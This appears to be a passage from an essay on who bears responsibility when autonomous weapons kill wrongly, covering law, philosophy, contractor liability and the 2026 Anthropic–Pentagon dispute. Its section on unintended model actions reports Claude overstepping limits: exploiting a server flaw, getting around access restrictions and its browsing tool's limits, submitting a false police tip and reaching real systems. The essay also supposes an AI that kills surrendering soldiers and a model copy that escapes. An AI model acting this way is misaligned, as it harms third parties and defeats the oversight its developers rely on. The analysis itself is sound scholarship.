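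Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an aircraft controlled by an AI deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that killing them would frighten the rest of the enemy. Sparrow asks whether anyone could fairly take the blame.

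The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that limitation. If the weapon learns, the programmers could not have predicted everything it would do. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we don't blame for what their grown children do after leaving home.

The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible, because armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose where to land, and the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it seems to blame the officer who sent it. Sparrow thinks that a machine can be responsible only if people could punish it, and that they cannot punish a machine that cannot suffer.

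Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths it causes.

His argument covers fewer cases than it might seem to. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, separates easy cases from hard ones. A case is easy if an engineer programs a weapon to hunt civilians or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack, because the weapon is then just a means of committing a crime. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no human intended the harm or acted carelessly.

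Oimann also thinks that some critics miss the point of Sparrow's argument, which asks whether an individual who used the weapon deserves moral blame for a particular result. These critics reply that engineers have duties too, so somebody can always be held responsible. But a rifle maker's duty to build a safe rifle doesn't tell us whether a soldier was wrong to shoot. The responsibility gap also differs from the problem of many hands, because when many people contribute to a harm, it may still be fair to blame the group.

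### Landmines, bridges and accepted risks

Writers who think autonomous weapons are tools treat them like landmines when assigning blame. People blame whoever laid a landmine, not the mine itself, even though no human chose who would step on it. According to Oimann, two of these writers, Johnson and Axinn, describe a weapon's decisions as merely delayed human decisions. The lawyer Marco Sassòli argues that a weapon and a combatant differ in kind, so a weapon does not gradually become a soldier as its software improves.

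The law on mines supports this view. Under a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, each side in a war is responsible for the mines it uses, whether or not anyone foresaw who would step on them, and has to clear or maintain them.

But a soldier who buries a mine knows exactly what it will do, just not who will come along. The commander at the river knew who was there but not what the AI would do. Sparrow could therefore accept everything people say about mines and still worry about the drones. Oimann finds that much of the disagreement depends on whether a writer compares the weapon to a conventional weapon or to a soldier. A drone that dives at any radar it detects is much like a mine, while an AI that plans the whole defence of a river is doing an officer's job.

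Another reply is that armies already tolerate the gap. Oimann attributes versions of this argument to Patrick Taylor Smith and Dan Saxon, who point out that human soldiers also do things their commanders neither ordered nor expected. In October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, saying that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

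Kunduz is strong evidence that a massacre can lead to no criminal convictions even when humans make every decision. It is weaker evidence of a gap in moral responsibility, because investigators identified people who had made avoidable mistakes.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller say that some deaths are simply accidents. They compare a weapon to a bridge, which engineers design to withstand certain conditions. If it collapses in those conditions, somebody is responsible, perhaps the engineer, the contractor or a driver whose lorry was too heavy. If it collapses in a storm that was deliberately left out of the design standard because it was so rare, perhaps nobody is, and we would call the deaths tragic without looking for a culprit. Oimann observes that this argument explains away the responsibility gap without closing it.

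The comparison with bridges is persuasive for freak failures, but the killing at the river wasn't a freak failure. Soldiers surrender in almost every war, so a weapon that can't recognise surrender fails in conditions that any tester should have included. Bridges also mostly endanger the people who benefit from them, while enemy soldiers and civilians who live by the river have no say in what error rate is acceptable for the weapon.

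A more direct answer is that the commander is responsible because she accepted the risk. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that an officer could sign a "blank cheque", knowingly agreeing in advance to answer for whatever a military robot does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard similarly describe people who willingly take a "moral gambit" when they use such a weapon. Both approaches would give the public someone to hold to account. But a person can agree to be punished without deserving it, as when an officer takes responsibility for a mistake that was not really their fault.

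The argument is more convincing if the commander is to blame for taking the risk rather than for the killing. Driving drunk is wrong no matter who is on the road. Similarly, an officer who sends out a thousand armed drones without knowing how they treat prisoners has done something wrong as soon as the drones launch.

This is a problem for Sparrow, whose hard cases need a weapon so unpredictable that nobody could foresee what it did, but predictable enough that using it wasn't careless. Such weapons may exist, but there can't be very many. If an AI's behaviour surprises its own engineers, that is a good reason not to give it drones. A defender of the responsibility gap could still say that recklessness seems far too small a wrong to account for a massacre, and that a commander who took a reasonable risk that turned out badly would not be to blame at all.

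### A gap that institutions create

If the commander did not know how the AI would behave, it may be because nobody tested it against surrendering soldiers, or because the test results never reached her. If the operator had no time to step in, it may be because an official decided that one person should supervise too many drones. On this view, the gap comes mostly from choices that armies make and could change. An army could, for example, forbid anyone to use a weapon until a named officer had read its test results and signed for them.

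Handing decisions to an AI does not have to weaken responsibility. Oimann points out that officers have always given orders to people who have some freedom in how they carry them out, and that responsibility still flows up the chain of command. This seems to be the best reply to Sparrow, at least for weapons that an army has bought, tested and approved. Oimann also doubts that better records of an AI's reasoning could close the responsibility gap alone, because they would show what caused a killing but not who deserved the blame for it.

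Armies often divide the choices among many people. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found several contributing causes, including the software's classification criteria, the rules for firing, the Patriot crew's training and probably a fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Somebody had decided or was responsible for each of these, but no single person had both the knowledge and the authority to prevent the shootdown.

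When a system like this fails, the easiest person to blame is the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An army could put an operator in front of every AI just so it could say a human was always responsible, but that operator would not deserve the blame.

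### Command responsibility, element by element

Command responsibility is the most promising rule for prosecuting a commander, because it does not require the commander to have ordered the crime or wanted it. But a court cannot convict a commander just because somebody ought to answer for the killing. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must prove the elements set out in Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

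| Element | With soldiers | With the AI at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | The commander's forces committed a crime | An AI has no guilty mind in law, so there may be no crime |
| Superior and subordinate | The soldiers answered to the commander, officially or in practice | "Forces" and "subordinates" have always meant people |
| Effective control | The commander could really prevent or punish crimes | She may be able to switch the AI off, but cannot punish it |
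| Knowledge | She knew, or should have known, about the crimes | She may know how often the AI makes mistakes, but not that it will make this one |
| Failure to act | She did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them | She can restrict the AI, but no prosecutor can charge it |
| Result | The crimes happened because she failed to control her forces properly | Better supervision might have made no difference at the speed of the attack |

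The worst problem with holding a commander liable under Article 28 is that the AI may not be able to commit a crime. Article 28 makes commanders liable for crimes that somebody else committed, just as an accomplice normally helps with somebody else's crime, so it would not apply if the AI cannot commit one. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would argue that the same caution should stop a judge from treating the AI as a soldier.

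Prosecutors could try to treat the operator as the subordinate. If he committed a war crime by launching the drones, the commander might be responsible for failing to stop him. This would work if the operator knew that the AI killed prisoners, but not in a hard case, where he is innocent too.

Effective control is less of an obstacle than people often assume. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal defined it as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. In some ways it is easier to prevent crimes by drones than by soldiers, since a commander can program limits on where drones fly and for how long, while soldiers may ignore such limits. But the commander's control may end at launch if the enemy jams the radio link. According to Oimann, a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya may have hunted retreating soldiers without a data connection to an operator. In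 such a case, a court would have to look mainly at what the commander did before launch.

The knowledge requirement could help prosecutors convict a military commander, who is liable if she should have known about the crimes, even if she didn't. Civilian superiors are harder to convict, because prosecutors must show that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The general who used the AI would therefore be at greater risk of conviction than the defence minister who bought it.

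What a commander should have known also changes over time. The first time the drones kill surrendering soldiers, she may not have foreseen it. If she sends the same AI to another river without changing anything, she can hardly claim that a repeat was unforeseeable. But another commander may never hear about the first incident unless somebody keeps a record. The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. The repository would make the weapons safer and make it much harder for commanders to plead ignorance.

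### The Bemba case

Prosecutors have trouble with command responsibility even when all the subordinates are human. In October 2002, Jean-Pierre Bemba, a rebel leader in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, sent about 1,500 troops into the Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. The troops murdered, raped and looted until the following March. In 2016 Bemba became the first person the ICC convicted on the basis of command responsibility, and the judges sentenced him to 18 years.

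Two years later, the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that some of the crimes he had been convicted of were not properly part of the charges, and that the trial judges had been wrong to find that he had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures. He had set up an inquiry, publicly warned his troops, had a few of them tried, and written to the United Nations representative in the country. The trial judges had thought these efforts inadequate and partly meant to protect his movement's reputation.

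The majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges must not use hindsight to list things he could have done. They thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is to investigate troops in a foreign country from a distance. The two dissenters would have upheld the conviction.

Prosecutors in this case had thousands of pages of evidence and 5,000 victims taking part, but they lost on whether the commander had done enough. There was no question that the troops could commit crimes or that "forces" included them.

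The commander of an AI could point to similar measures, such as reporting the fault to the manufacturer, asking for new software and reducing the number of flights. The ruling could help such a commander, especially as people who run drones from a headquarters are usually far from the fighting. But Bemba's distance mattered because it made investigating his soldiers harder. A court might reasonably expect more of a commander whose AI keeps full records and obeys an order to land than it did of Bemba, because she can find out what happened and ground the drones the same afternoon, even from hundreds of miles away.

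### What an operator has to intend

Prosecutors could avoid Article 28 by charging the operator or the commander with the killing itself, but they would then have to prove intent and knowledge under Article 30. The accused must have meant to cause the death or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have read as close to certainty.

The operator at the river meant to stop an armed unit. If he had no reason to expect the unit to surrender or the AI to ignore a surrender, he did not mean to kill prisoners or know that he would.

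The more drones people launch, the less Article 30 may protect them. Suppose the AI attacks the wrong people in one attack out of 20, and the errors are independent. Somebody who launches one drone has a 5 per cent chance of causing a wrongful attack. With 20 drones the chance is about 64 per cent, and with a thousand it is practically 100 per cent, with about 50 wrongful attacks expected. The person who launches a thousand knows that some will go wrong, though not which ones.

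It isn't clear that a court would add the risks together in this way. Even if it did, an attack that kills civilians can be lawful under the law of war. The crime of attacking civilians requires somebody to make them the object of the attack, and a separate crime covers attacks that the accused knows will do clearly excessive harm compared with the military advantage. A commander who foresaw 50 mistakes could argue that she targeted none of the victims and that holding the river justified the harm. The calculation would still put her at greater legal risk than an operator who launched a single drone.

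Requiring a human to approve each attack does not necessarily solve the problem of responsibility. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person that an AI system called Lavender recommended as a target, and that about 10 per cent of the recommendations were wrong. The Israeli military has disputed accounts of how it uses the system. At those rates, one operator could approve a thousand targets in less than six hours, and about a hundred of them would be mistaken. The operator would have made every decision knowing little beyond the AI's output. Prosecutors might find it easier to prove knowledge against the officers who set the pace and had seen the error rate.

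National courts have more options, because many countries punish reckless or negligent killing and American military law makes neglect of duty an offence. A court martial could therefore convict the commander for carelessness without proof that she or the AI intended harm. But the army would have to be willing to prosecute its own officer, and the sentence would probably be light for the deaths of a whole unit.

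### When only the state is responsible

The rules for states avoid most of these difficulties. Under articles the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. What soldiers do in an official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders. Nobody has to prove that an individual had a guilty mind, unless the obligation itself depends on one.

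The army at the river is fairly easy to connect with what its drones did, because people in the army bought the AI, armed it and sent it there. A lawyer doesn't have to decide whether the AI was a soldier, a tool or something else.

The rules still don't make a state responsible for everything that goes wrong. Some duties in war require only feasible precautions, so an army that made a reasonable mistake after careful checks may not have broken any. If an AI took over the army's drones against its wishes, the attack would probably not count as the state's own act, any more than a murder with a stolen army rifle would. The state might still be responsible for failing to guard the drones properly. Its legal connection to the harm therefore weakens as the AI escapes its control more completely.

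Victims may get very little even when a state is clearly in the wrong. In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but ordered no compensation because it was not certain that Serbia could have stopped the killing. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over an invasion and claimed more than $11 billion. The court made its final award, $325 million, in 2022. Only states can bring cases to this court, and both sides must consent in some form. Any award goes to the government, which might not pass the money on to victims.

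Survivors usually can't sue a foreign state in their own country's courts either. In 2012, the same court ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian victims of Nazi crimes sue it in Italian courts. Armies sometimes pay victims voluntarily. After Kunduz, the US military made condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, without admitting legal liability.

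Rebecca Crootof has proposed a more generous system, "war torts", in which states would pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove fault. It would help victims and give armies a financial reason to test their weapons. But it would not fully satisfy Sparrow, because taxpayers would pay and no person would have to admit responsibility for the deaths.

### Washington and Geneva in 2026

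According to the Lieber Institute, the United States holds that commanders, operators and those who design or approve autonomous weapons remain accountable for them. American diplomats argue that the law of war already requires human judgement in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They also oppose any single standard of human control, because a gun that defends a base against drones may need much less supervision than a drone searching for targets in a city.

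At talks in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, or of human judgement and control. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The wording matters because blame usually requires both knowledge and control, and "judgement" leaves out control. An operator could exercise careful judgement before a launch and then have no way to stop the drones if the enemy surrendered. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic made a similar point about the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons. They said that "control" covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm, and criticised the Pentagon for deleting several references to "loss of control".

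The United States would answer that control before launch can be enough, as it is with missiles that nobody can recall. This is reasonable for a missile with a known target, but harder to accept for an AI that may spend hours deciding whom to attack.

The White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive by early September. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it places accountability for military AI within the chain of command and not with outside regulators. The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders responsible for following its rules on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, but does not mention who is responsible for a wrongful attack. The memorandum does define the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which leaves no place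 in it for an AI.

It also tells the security agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. If the Pentagon succeeds, the company that made the AI at the river could not stop the AI even if the company's engineers saw what was happening. The state would have more control, so the case for holding it responsible would be stronger.

In a letter to the Pentagon about the new directive, published by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, some senators warn against shortening tests, reducing safeguards or limiting the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Testing matters to responsibility as well as to safety, because a commander can know about an AI's faults only if somebody has looked for them.

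The Senate committee's draft bill would go further than the directive by requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. But according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

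In 2019, the countries in the Geneva talks adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to machines. Almost every government can agree to that principle because it doesn't specify which human is responsible or what that person must have been able to know and do.

Attempts to turn the principle into law have gone slowly. Before the weapons convention's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Decisions under the convention require consensus,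 so any member can block a stronger text. Activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that some would see it less favourably.

Even a binding treaty would place its duties on states, so to convict the commander at the river, a country would still need an offence that fits what she did, such as carelessly using a weapon whose behaviour she had no good reason to trust. That offence would not depend on whether an AI can commit a crime, and countries could add it to their own military law without waiting for the talks in Geneva to produce a treaty.

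## AI developers and weapons manufacturers

The commander at the river could say that she did not know how the AI would treat soldiers who surrendered. The company that made the AI is more likely to have known, or at least to have been able to find out. How much responsibility the company should bear depends on how its model came to control the drones.

| Situation | What the developer could foresee | What it could control |
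|---|---|---|
| A company builds the drones to order | The kind of target, the conditions and many of the likely mistakes | Design and testing, then updates if the army wants them |
| The army puts a general model into the drones | That a customer might use the model in a weapon, but not the sensors, orders or targets | The terms of sale and what the model refuses to do, then very little on the army's own computers |
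| The model acts against everyone's instructions | The type of misbehaviour, if tests or earlier incidents revealed it, but not the time or place | Training and internet access, then any copies on its own servers |

Robert Sparrow would excuse programmers who warned the army about a weapon's limits, or who could not have predicted what it would learn. A warning is a fairly good excuse for a company that builds drones to order, because the army can then refuse to buy them. Unpredictability is a poor excuse, because the company knows that its drones will face enemy soldiers, some of whom will surrender, and it should test how the drones respond when they do.

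Unpredictability is a better excuse for the developer of a general model, which other customers use to write emails and code. If the army connects the model to cameras and steering controls and retrains it on its own footage, the developer's tests are no longer much of a guide to how the weapon will behave. But a developer that sells to an army has little reason to be surprised when the army uses its model for war. If the developer learned about the killings and kept supplying the model, it might be an accomplice, like the chemical suppliers.

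### Legal shields in the United States

People injured by a product in the United States can usually sue its manufacturer. Military suppliers have had two extra defences.

The first dates from a helicopter crash. In 1983, a US Marine helicopter came down in the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

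1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority thought that the government should decide how to balance safety against military performance, and that suppliers would otherwise pass the cost of lawsuits on to it.

This defence suits hatches better than AI. An army can specify which way a hatch opens, but specifying how a trained model should treat a man who drops his rifle but keeps running is much harder, because nobody writes that behaviour into the software line by line. The third condition also gives suppliers a reason to disclose the dangers they know about, but not to look for others. A company that never tested its AI on surrendering soldiers would have no known danger to warn about.

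The second defence comes from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence but excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime. In 1988 an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, extending the exception to the companies.

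Suppliers lost much of this protection in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. An employee of Fluor, a military contractor, wounded the soldier Winston Hencely in a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. Hencely sued, accusing Fluor of failing to keep track of the bomber. The lower court blocked the suit because Fluor was supporting the army in a war zone. In April 2026 the justices voted six to three to let it proceed, and pointed out that the combatant activities exception does not itself cover contractors. *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, says *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed it to do what the claim is about.

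At the river, the army authorised the AI to choose targets, and the manufacturer would argue that this authorisation covered every target the AI chose. The victims' families would reply that nobody authorised the killing of prisoners. If courts agreed with the families, a manufacturer's legal risk would grow as the army left more decisions to its software. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices.

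The families would still have to persuade an American court to judge a battle in another country. They would want the AI's logs and the commander's orders, which the army would probably classify. According to the law firm Freshfields, the three dissenting justices in *Hencely* warned that such cases could require secret documents and the cross-examination of military commanders. American soldiers injured by their own side's drones may benefit more from the ruling. They generally can't sue the government for injuries in service, so they may only be able to sue the manufacturer.

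### The military exemption in Europe

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the better framework for lethal force.

The Act therefore doesn't cover a drone sold only to armies. It still covers a general model that a company also sells to the public, and it requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But if an army builds such a model into a weapon that has no other use, the Act doesn't cover the weapon. The developer still has duties for the model, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check what happens when the model is steering a drone.

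The exemption does not protect companies from lawsuits as *Boyle* does, because the Act sets rules and fines but doesn't let victims claim compensation. The EU's new product liability directive may help victims more. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, including software, and lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving that the company was careless. They still have to prove the defect, which is difficult when the product is designed to kill people, and a court may instead apply the law of the country where the battle took place.

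### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof first proposed "war torts" for serious violations by autonomous weapons, and in a later article extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. Neither version makes the developer pay victims directly, but a state that had to pay might write contracts that let it recover the money from a supplier whose product failed.

States have accepted a similar rule for space objects. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches an object is liable for any damage it causes on the ground, with no need to prove fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Governments may have agreed to this rule because satellites seldom hit anyone. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would cost them much more in a war.

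Another proposal is strict liability for the companies, which many countries already impose on people who use explosives or keep dangerous animals. It would remove the reward for not testing, because a company would pay for the faults it missed as well as those it knew about. Its effect would depend on the size of the payments. Suppose that 5 per cent of a thousand attacks kill the wrong person, and that $2 million of extra testing would cut this to 1 per cent, saving 40 lives. At $6,000 per death, the condolence payment after Kunduz, the company would avoid only $240,000 in payments and would be better off not testing. At $1 million per death, it would avoid $40 million.

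Companies would add the expected payments to their prices, as the judges in *Boyle* feared. That isn't obviously bad, because an army would have a reason to buy reliable drones if unreliable ones were more expensive. But if only one company can supply what the army wants, the army may pay the higher price or promise to cover the company's losses, and the incentive would disappear.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

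In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, tried to keep its model out of some weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises both sides' positions, based on a court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term.

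Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said in a public statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon said it did not want to build autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. The dispute was therefore less about a particular weapon than about who should decide. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the Trump administration held that a private company's rules should not constrain military policy.

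On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Officials then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI had already signed a contract that allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes. The contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its policy, so the contract gives OpenAI less control than Anthropic had asked for.

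The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the measures before her to be "unlawful retaliation" and blocked them. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

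On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former officials supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

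### Is permitting a use the same as choosing it?

Suppose Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the army had then put Claude in the drones at the river. Anthropic would have known about the danger, because its chief executive had described it, and it could have refused. American courts recognise negligent entrustment, which covers someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. A developer does something similar if it sells its model for a weapon while thinking the model is too unreliable for that weapon.

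The developer could offer the weak defence that it permitted only lawful uses and that killing prisoners is unlawful. Using an unreliable weapon may be lawful until it kills the wrong people, and the developer knew the weapon was unreliable.

A better objection is that blaming developers for what they permit would punish the careful ones. A company that studied its model and published the faults would look guiltier than one that never checked. To avoid this, courts could hold developers responsible for faults that reasonable testing would have found, as well as those they knew about. How much testing courts expect could depend on whether the company sells to armies.

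Refusing also did not keep AI out of the Pentagon. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described how quickly officials were replacing Claude. The availability of a replacement doesn't excuse a company that agrees, any more than it excused Bruno Tesch, but it limits how much one company's refusal can protect the public.

Government pressure also affects how to divide the blame. Losing contracts is a much smaller threat than death, so it would not amount to duress. Still, if the Pentagon can exclude any supplier that sets limits, some of the real choice shifts from the supplier to the state. A state that insists on deciding how to use a model should accept most of the responsibility for that decision.

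The two sides also disagreed about how much control a developer keeps after delivery. The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch and could not log in to the Pentagon's systems. If Anthropic is right, it had a good deal of control over the model before delivery and almost none afterwards. It could then be to blame for supplying a model it knew was unsuitable, but not for failing to stop an attack.

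### When a model ignores its instructions

Contract terms bind customers, but they don't stop a model from acting in ways nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

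On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

The police learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date. If Anthropic had not told them, the police would probably never have known.

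Pretending to have information about a crime is an offence in Pennsylvania only if the person knows they have none. Nobody at Anthropic meant to mislead the police, so it is hard to see whom a prosecutor could charge. The company took responsibility for the incident by disclosing it, briefing the White House and changing how it trains its models. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

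The tip was only partly a case of a model acting against everyone's instructions. Anthropic was unlucky with the model, but it was also careless about the test. It had let Claude act on random live web pages, and somebody could have foreseen that a few of them would have forms with real consequences. A weapons case would probably also involve both human carelessness and bad luck with the model, and investigators would ask why an AI that seized drones had access to their controls.

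Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were less serious than four earlier ones in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the earlier incidents happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

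The search for those incidents also suggests how hard it is to find misbehaviour afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of Claude's work and found three incidents. It missed the fourth, which happened in January, and found it only in August while gathering records to share with the evaluation group METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. No outsider, including the police, could have done this without the company's help.

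*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that a new White House task force has told AI companies they must disclose unauthorised behaviour immediately, calling this "not optional". Without a law and penalties behind it, the demand relies on companies to report themselves.

### How much should fall on developers

Developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. If a model doesn't recognise surrender, its developer may be able to fix the fault once for every customer, whereas each army would have to discover it separately. Commanders can't study the training data, and the people the drones target can't do anything about the fault. The law professor Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and argued that accident law should generally make that party pay. Developers also have money,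 so victims would be more likely to receive compensation.

But developers do not choose the targets. Whether a model's error rate is acceptable depends on what the army uses it for, and a fault that hardly matters when the model sorts supply records may be deadly when it selects people to attack. If the model runs on a classified network, the developer may not know that the army has connected it to drones or that it has begun to make mistakes. If developers bore most of the responsibility, commanders might take less care, since they would be blamed less for their mistakes.

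The objection about secrecy is convincing when the army has adapted a general model itself, but much weaker when a company built the whole weapon and knew its purpose. Armies could also reduce the problem by letting a few of the developer's staff with security clearances see reports of failures. Developers who received these reports would have less excuse for not fixing a fault, and some might prefer not to see them.

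The objection that developers don't choose the targets hardly applies to a model that acts on its own, because no commander chose them either. While the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer should bear most of the responsibility, because it trained the model, can read its records and can switch it off. If a copy escaped to computers the developer doesn't control, the developer would still be to blame for poor security, but it could no longer stop the copy and would not have chosen anything the copy did next.

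## Whether the AI system itself can be held responsible

Suppose the AI at the river recognised that the soldiers had surrendered, but killed them because it calculated that guarding them would tie up drones it needed elsewhere. The commander, the operator and the developer may all have excuses. Most philosophers think it would be a mistake to blame the AI, even though it made the decision and seems the obvious culprit. They disagree about what the AI lacks that would make it blameworthy, and future systems may have some of the qualities they mention.

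### What blame would require

*Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on autonomous weapons, gives three usual conditions for moral responsibility: a person must choose freely, know the circumstances and be able to act on their intentions at the time. It also distinguishes "bad apples", soldiers who know how to behave and deliberately do otherwise, from "mad apples", who can no longer tell what they ought to do and so are not responsible in the same way. An AI that mistook a surrendering soldier's raised hands for an aimed rifle would fail the knowledge condition. One that recognised the surrender and fired anyway looks more like a bad apple, provided it understood why killing someone who has surrendered is wrong.

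That kind of understanding is hard to establish, because a language model can write a good essay against killing prisoners whether or not the essay influences what it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current models' failures are evidence against robust moral competence, even though their answers can be appropriate and persuasive. A model can, for example, answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of a stable one. If the AI would have spared the soldiers had the commander worded her order slightly differently, it is hard to treat the killing as expressing its values. But people are inconsistent too. Many of Milgram's participants would have behaved differently if the experimenter had given instructions by telephone instead of in person, and we still blame people who hurt others on command.

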